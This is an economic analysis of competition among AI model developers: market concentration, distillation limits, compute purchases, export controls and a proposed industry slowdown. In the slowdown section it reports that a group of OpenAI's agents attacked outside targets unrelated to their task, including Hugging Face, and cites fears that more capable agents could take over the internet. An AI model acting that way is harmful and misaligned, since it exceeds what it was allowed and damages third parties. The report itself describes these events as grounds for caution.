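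The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models. Their report says that the top American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. If Congress adopted the ban before better American models existed, deployers with government customers would depend much more on a few American developers, who could pressure them more easily.

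Access to Chinese models may also become more limited. According to the chairmen, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A deployer could keep running a model it had already downloaded, but its product would fall behind as newer models came out.

### Has any group of developers acted together?

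No public case shows AI developers jointly cutting off or squeezing a deployer. In the disputes above, competition between developers helped the deployers. Windsurf could still offer its users Google's model when Anthropic withdrew Claude. OpenAI hired Steinberger, who kept sharing workarounds for Anthropic's restriction.

The clauses against training competing models come closest to joint conduct, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have one. But each company would have reason to stop rivals from copying its model even without an agreement, so the similarity is weak evidence of one. The clauses also do little harm to a deployer that doesn't plan to train a model.

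A joint refusal would work only if every supplier of a good enough model kept to it. Suppose three developers each sell a coding tool, and a start-up's rival tool cuts each one's profit by 1.5 a period. If all three refuse to supply the start-up, it closes and the developers lose nothing. If one developer supplies it alone, that developer earns 3 from the start-up and loses 1.5 on its own tool, a net gain of 1.5. Once the others find out, they supply the start-up too. Each then earns 1 from it and loses 1.5, a net loss of 0.5 a period.

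A developer that defects therefore gains 1.5 now and loses 0.5 in every later period. Cooperating is better only if the discount factor *d* is at least 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the incumbent that fought alone. Quick detection would lower this threshold, but it can be hard to see which developer supplies a deployer. The public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 ran on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the model.

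The example also assumes that all three developers have a coding tool to protect. A developer without one would lose nothing by supplying the start-up and would want its business. To shut the start-up out, the cloud companies that resell models would have to refuse as well, and an agreement among all these companies would carry far more legal risk than one company's decision to drop a customer.

Even if the incumbents refused to supply a deployer at all, it could keep using any model it had already downloaded. To shut it out, they would have to wait for that model to become obsolete and then keep the deployer from getting a newer one. They could not do that while any capable developer still published its weights, but a government ban could partly block access to newer models without any agreement among the incumbents.

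## Can the leading developers keep out a new model developer?

A deployer can leave its supplier only if other developers offer good models, so its freedom to switch depends on whether the leading developers can keep newcomers out of model-building. Their ability to do that depends partly on how much of the industry they already hold, which varies widely with what one counts.

### How concentrated is the industry?

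Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. One firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

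| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.45 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.84 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.42 | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.26 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.04 | 101 |
| All five | 6,127,000 | 100 | 2,219 |

An HHI of 2,219 is above the threshold, but the lowest possible score for five firms is 2,000, when their shares are equal. Another Epoch AI article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), reports that the five probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. If so, their shares of the world total would be less than half as large, and they would add fewer than 555 points to a worldwide HHI. The estimates are also rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google shares its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers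 and other uses.

Spending by businesses is more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Among consumers, ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

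| Measure | Leader | Second | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of five US developers, December 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | Google, 26% | 2,219 |
| Business spending on model APIs, 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | OpenAI, 31% | about 4,100 |
| US business spending on open-weight models, 2026 | Moonshot, 61% | DeepSeek, 15% | about 4,100 |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | ChatGPT, 81% | No rival reaches 10% | about 6,700 |

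The chatbot figure comes from the web-traffic company Similarweb, whose own report described the opposite trend in July. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report as describing a market that was both booming and splintering. ChatGPT's sessions had been flat for a year but began rising again that month.

Revenue is the hardest measure to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI count it differently. Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that if a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts all $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI's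 annualized revenue was $50 billion on its own method and $70 billion on Anthropic's, compared with $81 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue was therefore 62 or 86 per cent of Anthropic's, depending on the method used for OpenAI.

The two companies are far ahead of other start-ups by either method. They earn 89 per cent of the combined revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google and Meta, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as the two do.

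*全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports from Menlo's data that open-weight models process 19 per cent of the tokens that American businesses use but receive only 4 per cent of the revenue. Price explains nearly all of the difference. A million tokens cost $0.13 on average from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one, and at those prices 19 per cent of the tokens would bring in about 4 per cent of the revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models and attracts customers who shop around, Chinese models handle over 60 per cent of tokens.

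The money matters to a lock-out because it helps incumbents fight a new developer, and the tokens matter because they show whether customers have alternatives. Neither makes the incumbents' position secure. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 per cent in one year. But the concentration index for API spending rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 in the same year, so most of Google's lost share went to the other two incumbents.

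### Who has got in since 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company financed by a hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 solved hard problems in mathematics and programming about as well as OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download R1's weights, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

DeepSeek's Chinese rivals were doing badly at the time. Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles* describes the difficulties of six well-known start-ups, including Moonshot and Zhipu. Those two had seemed beaten but came back within two years. By September 2026, Moonshot was earning four times as much as DeepSeek from American businesses that pay for open models, and Zhipu was close behind DeepSeek.

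In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios reports that ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. This is consistent with Amodei's estimate, because those benchmarks measure general ability rather than hacking, and Epoch AI still finds open-weight models six to seven months behind on hacking.

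Meta had to enter the market twice. Its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, and Llama now receives 7 per cent of American spending on open models. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive and recruited researchers from its rivals. Muse Wonder has since put it back among the leaders. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was the fifth-largest user of computing power among American developers by the end of 2025. It is now part of SpaceXAI.

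Start-ups without a rich owner have had a harder time. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, at $32 billion in April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer runs, raised $2 billion that July. By the end of 2025, neither had released a model that competed with the leaders' best. This didn't require anyone to act against them, since $2 billion is a small sum compared with what the leaders spend.

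### How incumbents responded to DeepSeek

Investors reacted faster than the incumbents. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after the R1 release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competitor invigorating and promised to "pull up some releases". On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini, made it available to free users and priced it 63 per cent below the model it replaced.

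The release of o3-mini does not look like retaliation against DeepSeek. OpenAI had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January, and its price of $4.40 was still twice DeepSeek's. An incumbent that wanted to drive DeepSeek out would at least have matched its price.

OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models to train a competitor. Amodei published an essay arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. These complaints had a longer-lasting effect than the price cuts because they gave the companies and the US government a reason to restrict what Chinese developers could use.

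None of this stopped DeepSeek, and the number of companies developing language models kept rising. The model by Rey and colleagues can explain this. In it, rivals stay out if they expect a fight and cannot recover their entry costs before it starts. DeepSeek's entry was cheap by industry standards. It estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding research, failed experiments and staff. Its owner also paid for everything, so unlike Diapers.com, it had no outside investors whom a price war could scare off.

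### Price cuts

In 2026 OpenAI made price cuts that the Straits Times calls aggressive. The obvious target is Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI, but the cuts may well hurt newcomers too.

A general price war against open-weight newcomers would be very expensive. To match the average open model's price, closed developers would have to cut their prices by about four-fifths. If Anthropic had done so in the third quarter with the same usage, it would have given up almost $14 billion of its $17 billion in revenue. Lower prices would increase usage, but Anthropic would need the chips to serve it.

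Targeted price cuts would cost much less. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A newcomer that sells to large businesses has to win some of these customers or others like them, and an incumbent could offer each one a private discount when the newcomer approaches. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but private discounts are hard to detect from outside.

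Driving out an open-weight developer would also achieve less than driving out a closed one. After the developer shuts down, customers can keep using its last model and other companies can build on it, so published weights are even harder to remove from a market than the refineries of American Sugar's rivals were.

### Buying chips and memory first

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes about $70.7 billion of this in the year starting October 2026, or 35 times what Thinking Machines raised. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion.

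The entry game shows when such purchases could keep a newcomer out. Suppose a newcomer needs one large cluster of chips and would earn 4 by entering, while the incumbent's profit would fall from 10 to 4. If only one cluster is for sale, the incumbent can outbid the newcomer by paying slightly more than 4, which is less than the 6 it would otherwise lose. If two are for sale, the incumbent would have to pay about 8 for both to avoid losing 6, so it lets the newcomer in.

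The answer changes if the incumbent can use the chips. If each cluster is worth 3 to its ordinary business, buying one for 4 costs it only 1 on net, and it could buy five and still gain. This is closer to reality because Anthropic and OpenAI are both short of computing power. Nobody could then tell from the purchase whether the incumbent meant to block the newcomer or only to serve its own customers, and the newcomer would face the same problem either way.

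For now, enough computing power remains outside the leading developers' control for a new developer to enter the market. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, because their computing power is growing faster than the world's total. If the top five had 40 per cent and tripled their computing power while the world's doubled, they would have 60 per cent.

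Memory may become scarce for newcomers sooner, because three companies make most of it. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month, which analysts estimated at as much as 40 per cent of world output. The letters were not binding, and OpenAI wanted the memory for its own data centres. Even so, a start-up buying memory in such a market would find fewer sellers and higher prices.

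Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. That capacity resembles the idle machines in Dixit's model. If demand fell, Anthropic would do better to sell Claude cheaply than to leave paid-for chips idle, and a newcomer would know it. But SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so Anthropic could probably rent out its spare chips instead. The contracts also endanger Anthropic, since the $70.7 billion is not far below its yearly sales at the current rate.

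### Deals with cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI own very few chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* (2026), they rent nearly all of their computing power, Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All of these companies except Oracle also develop models.

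A newcomer could therefore end up renting chips from a competitor. Google competes with Anthropic but still rents it chips, because the rent is worth a great deal and Anthropic could go to Amazon instead. A small newcomer would pay less, so a cloud company would lose little revenue by turning it away.

Exclusive deals have been getting weaker. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025, but OpenAI now uses several others as well. An exclusive deal ties one developer to one cloud company and leaves the other cloud companies looking for customers. To shut out a newcomer, all the large cloud companies would have to refuse it, and so would smaller ones such as CoreWeave. Each would want the business that the others had turned down. Developers would have the same problem if they tried to jointly refuse a deployer.

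### Hiring and buying the newcomer

Incumbents have removed more rival developers through deals than through price competition. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised $1.3 billion the year before, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. All three start-ups then stopped trying to build leading general-purpose models.

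The result resembles what happened to the independent sugar refiners, without the price war. The start-ups could not meet their training costs, and a deal repaid their investors. Because such a deal brings incumbents skilled people, they gain even if it deters nobody, so they don't have to commit to anything or share the cost.

Leading developers can weaken a newcomer by hiring its staff, without any deal. In 2025 Meta recruited the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence and a co-founder of Thinking Machines, and in January 2026 two more of Thinking Machines' founders returned to OpenAI. Losing three researchers does more harm to a start-up that has a few dozen than to a company that has thousands.

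Staff also leave the incumbents to start rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and California law generally doesn't let employers bar people from joining or starting a competitor. High pay at the incumbents makes starting a rival more expensive, but the incumbents have also trained most of the people who could start one.

Competition authorities have had trouble with these deals because nobody formally buys the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been too weak a competitor to matter. By that reasoning, most deals with struggling newcomers would be allowed. American companies largely can't buy Chinese developers such as Moonshot, because neither government is likely to allow it.

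### Limits on distillation

Distillation is far cheaper than most other things a newcomer needs. At Fable's July price of $50 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens of its answers cost $500,000. An incumbent that refuses to sell them loses only that revenue and protects a model that may have cost billions to develop. It would refuse even if it expected no other newcomers, so its threat to refuse is believable without a reputation for refusing or a prior commitment to do so.

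In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said that Moonshot ran an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Fable 5 came out in June, so its answers could have contributed only to the last weeks of K3's training, though answers from earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

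The limits appear to be working to some extent. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One reason was that American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu was still able to release GLM-5.4, which is built on an older model a quarter of that size. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 performs as well as much larger models.

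Incumbents would find it hard to close this route completely. A newcomer needs only one good model to learn from, so Anthropic gains little by blocking it if OpenAI does not. The newcomer could also learn from a good open-weight model, and nobody else can count its queries if it runs the model on its own machines. An American start-up could learn from Kimi in this way.

Whether such limits lock out newcomers depends on one's view of distillation. A developer that can match the leaders only by copying their answers has arguably not shown that it can compete on cost and quality. Kratsios called ordinary distillation fair and objected to the covert kind. But the incumbents trained their first models on other people's writing, mostly without permission. A newcomer may reasonably object when the incumbents forbid it to learn from their output in a similar way.

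### Are unreleased models like idle capacity?

The leading developers have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell. Parekh writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what these models can do. Dixit's model was about factories, and none of the sources here applies it to unreleased AI models, so the comparison that follows is an inference.

Suppose a newcomer spends 6 units of money to match the best model on sale, then earns 1 unit a month until an incumbent releases a better one. If the incumbents need nine months to train their next model, the newcomer earns 9 and profits by 3. If an incumbent already has a better model and needs only two months to test and launch it, the newcomer earns 2 and loses 4, so a newcomer that expects this will stay out of the market.

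The threat to release a better model would be believable, for a simpler reason than in Dixit's model. A better model wins customers, so the incumbent would want to release it once a rival had arrived. Until then, the incumbent might prefer to wait, because the stronger model may need more chips per user than the incumbent can spare, and selling it would let rivals distil it.

The comparison also fails in other ways. Idle machines keep their value for years, whereas a model held back for six months may have lost its lead. An incumbent that holds back its best model also loses customers to other incumbents. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so each has a strong reason to release early. A single dominant developer could wait with less risk of losing customers, as could several developers that had agreed on when to release.

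Newcomers also have to know that the stronger model exists. Developers sometimes announce models that only selected users can try, so newcomers learn of them too. Safety testing and a shortage of chips explain these limited releases just as well as deterrence does, so holding a model back is weak evidence of a plan to deter newcomers.

### Does AI-led research widen the lead?

An unreleased model is also useful inside the company that made it. OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, according to Epoch AI. If the best models speed up research, the companies that have them first may pull further ahead.

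Suppose a newcomer is six months of work behind the leader. Over the next year, AI makes the leader's research 20 per cent faster but the newcomer's only 10 per cent faster, because the newcomer has weaker models. The leader does work that would have taken 14.4 months without the speed-up, and the newcomer does 13.2 months' worth, so the gap grows to 7.2 months of work. If the newcomer can instead rent models as useful as the leader's, both speed up by 20 per cent. The gap stays at six months of work, which the newcomer can now cover in five months.

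Access to the leaders' models therefore matters a great deal here. Anthropic's short-lived hidden limits on Fable 5 applied to this kind of work, and the leading developers' contract terms against building competing models also apply to it. Open-weight models a few months old would give a newcomer much of the benefit of that access.

Computing power may matter more than access. AI researchers still have to test their ideas on chips, and OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. That half was probably more than SpaceXAI's total computing power. A newcomer with equally good AI researchers but a twentieth of the chips would test far fewer ideas.

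Published estimates of the gap do not yet answer this question. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months, Raschka's of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Epoch AI's of six to seven months measure different abilities at different times. None of these series shows a lead growing as AI took over more of the research.

### What the US government does

The US government has probably slowed Chinese developers more than any company has. Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so many of them rent advanced chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

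The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Slower releases would leave it further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If each model is three months behind the frontier at release and falls another month behind every month until the next, Moonshot is six months behind on average with a release every six months. With one release a year, it is nine months behind on average and fifteen just before each release. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as the most that Chinese models may fall behind.

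Zhipu's delay has both private and public causes. American developers' safeguards held up GLM-5.5 first, and the new rule could now push it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise describes the U.S. government and American rivals clamping down at the same time. The distinction matters because a company that wants to deny chips to a rival has to buy them, while a government only has to forbid the sale. A ban benefits all the incumbents and they pay nothing for it, so none can leave the others to pay. Amodei's essay shows that at least one incumbent asked for such controls, which American companies may lawfully do.

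But export controls exclude developers by nationality, not by age. They restrict Alibaba, a large and established company, as well as the newer Moonshot, but not a new American developer. The US government also revises the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. In May, the bureau confirmed in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that its licence rules cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

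The controls may even have made entry easier for others. Fortune (2026) attributes Chinese companies' preference for open models and low costs partly to their limited access to chips and capital. If so, American policy has encouraged cheap, open models, which are the hardest for incumbents to shut out and which newcomers elsewhere can build on. Newcomers may also find chips a little cheaper. Data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rent of an Nvidia B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and late November.

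## Would a slowdown agreed by the leading developers shut out others?

In 2026 the heads of several leading American developers proposed that frontier developers, including their own companies, agree to improve their models more slowly for safety reasons. These companies already benefited from export controls on their Chinese rivals. Newcomers could gain from such an agreement, because they catch up when the leaders slow down. But the leaders would want assurance that nobody would overtake them during the slowdown, and the rules that provide it could keep newcomers out.

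### From an open letter to a second essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Support was not limited to the largest companies, as John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, also signed.

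Slowing down has the same free-rider problem as a price war against a newcomer. Everyone benefits if one developer takes more care, but only that developer loses customers.

Amodei set out a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had become good enough at building its successors that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei feared that an equally misguided but more capable group could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

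In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. In the second step, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step would be legally difficult, and he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations between rivals.

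Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies involved and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down.

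On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. As Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports, they argue that the four companies agreed to a slowdown, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable.

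President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models: controls during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding, and the terms Mascellino describes include no limit on the pace of development.

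*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law with five principles. The table summarises them using the long quotations in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
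| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators access much like an employee's |
| Speed limit | Bar developers from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | Block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved too |

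Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the first three principles but would rather limit the computing power that developers use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds.

### How an agreement could keep newcomers out

Any pacing rule needs a threshold for which models it covers. Suppose the rule requires proof of safety before anyone trains a model above a capability score of 100. The leaders already sell models that score 110, and a newcomer's best model scores 90. If the rule exempts existing models, the newcomer has to pass a test that the leaders never took. The rule would then be a barrier to entry even under the strict definition, which counts only obstacles that the incumbents did not face.

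If the threshold instead moved with the frontier, so that the rule covered only models more capable than anything on sale, the leaders would have to stop for tests while newcomers caught up. The 60-to-90-day speed limit applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and its effect on newcomers depends on what that phrase means. The limit would rarely affect them if it means greater than the best model in the world, but would affect them constantly if it means greater than the developer's own last model, since newcomers often improve quickly.

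Delays matter as well as thresholds. In the example from the previous section, a newcomer spends 6 to match the best model on sale and earns 1 a month until an incumbent overtakes it nine months later. If mandatory tests delay the newcomer's launch by two months and the incumbent's next model still arrives on time, the newcomer earns 7 instead of 9, and its profit falls from 3 to 1. If the tests also delay the incumbent's next model by two months, the newcomer still earns for the full nine months.

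Many compliance costs also do not depend on a company's size. Suppose a law requires two $10 million audits a year, and that safety staff, record-keeping and hosting evaluators cost another $40 million. Two equally efficient developers each earn 20 cents of profit per dollar of sales before these costs.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $50 billion | $200 million |
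| Profit before compliance | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Cost of compliance | $60 million | $60 million |
| Profit after compliance | $9.94 billion | −$20 million |
| Compliance as a share of sales | 0.12% | 30% |

The small developer would need sales of $300 million to break even. A common fund would solve most of the problem. If the fund paid the $120 million for both companies and charged each the same share of its sales, about 0.24 per cent, the small developer would owe about $480,000.

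Lawmakers could exempt small companies from audits, but a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large one's, and that danger is the strongest reason for the audits. So far, Congress has considered placing the cost on large developers. A draft bill from June 2026 would have required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Newcomers would have been exempt until someone added them to the list. A narrower House bill in July proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers in general, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

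For a company that spends billions on training, $60 million a year changes little. It would matter more to an entrant that trains models cheaply, like DeepSeek, which estimated that V3's final training run cost less than a tenth of that. A compliance cost can also make an incumbent's threat to fight more effective. In the model by Rey and colleagues, a rival that expects a fight still enters if one period's profit of 4 covers its entry cost. If entry costs 3.5 and compliance adds 1, the total of 4.5 exceeds that profit, so the rival stays out and the incumbent never has to cut its prices.

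Newcomers would also depend on the evaluators. If few organisations are licensed to test frontier models, and the leaders have booked most of their time, a newcomer may wait months for a test that the leaders get at once. A newcomer might hesitate to show its methods to people who work at a rival's offices for much of the year. The tests will probably resemble the ones the leaders already run, since the six signatories of the Accord have agreed to write standards together. A company that already runs a test pays nothing extra when it becomes compulsory, but a newcomer may have to pay for it. Economists call the strategy of imposing such costs on competitors "raising rivals' costs".

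A slowdown agreed by the leading developers would shut out others only if companies that refused to take part faced consequences. A law could let the government block their models, a power Amodei wants it to have, subject to a defined administrative process. The government could also restrict its own purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists a "procurement gate" among the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. This gate would presumably stop agencies from buying from developers that do not comply. Losing those customers might not ruin a newcomer, but other large buyers could adopt the same condition.

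Private companies could impose a harsher penalty by refusing to supply outsiders. Google, which rents out chips, and Nvidia, which makes most of them, have signed the Accord. If the signatories agreed to sell chips only to developers that passed their audits, a newcomer would have trouble training a frontier model. The Accord, as Mascellino describes it, contains no such penalty.

### How a slowdown could let newcomers in

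If leaders slow down and newcomers don't, the gap between them closes. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year. They make six months' worth of progress while a newcomer at full speed makes twelve, so the newcomer catches up. In practice, catching up would probably take longer, because newcomers progress partly by learning from the leaders' models.

Lifland's forecasts suggest how much time the proposed rules would give followers. His group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improved model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it stayed in place throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to a training run would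 postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. All these figures are medians of wide ranges.

If Moonshot did not join a two-month delay, the delay would equal about two-thirds of the 93 days by which Raschka estimated it trailed the closed frontier, although the two figures measure different things. In September the Speaker of the US House warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (AFP, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026).

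The waiting period would also limit the advantage that leaders get from using their own unreleased models for research. In the earlier example, where AI sped up the leader's research by 20 per cent and the newcomer's by 10, the gap grew in a year from 6 to 7.2 months of work. Suppose the leader gets a better model every six months and must wait three months before using it for research. If it works at the newcomer's speed during each wait, its research is only 15 per cent faster on average, and the gap grows to 6.6 months.

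The effect of an agreement therefore depends heavily on what it restricts. A limit on training new models, or on using them for research, slows the leaders' progress. A limit only on releasing models would let them keep building better ones in private. Each could hold back its best model without losing customers to the others, and all could release their models as soon as a newcomer threatened them. Amodei's waiting period is the first kind of limit, since it does not stop a developer from selling the new model.

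Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have meant only that the leaders would not lose customers to one another. But the United States can keep its lead over China during a slowdown only if Chinese developers also slow down or something else holds them back. Amodei relies mainly on chip export controls to hold them back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that he also supports three bills that would tighten restrictions on China, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

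Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The longer a slowdown lasts, the more its supporters have to worry about developers who have not joined. An agreement that could stop reckless newcomers from overtaking the leaders for ten years would also hold back careful newcomers.

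### Who distrusts the proposals

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

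The history of cartels supports his concern about combining an exemption with a licensing rule. Levenstein and Suslow found that entry was a bigger problem for cartels than cheating. The incumbents would gain more from both measures than from either alone. An exemption would reduce their risk of prosecution for coordinating, and a licensing rule could keep out the new developers that high prices would attract.

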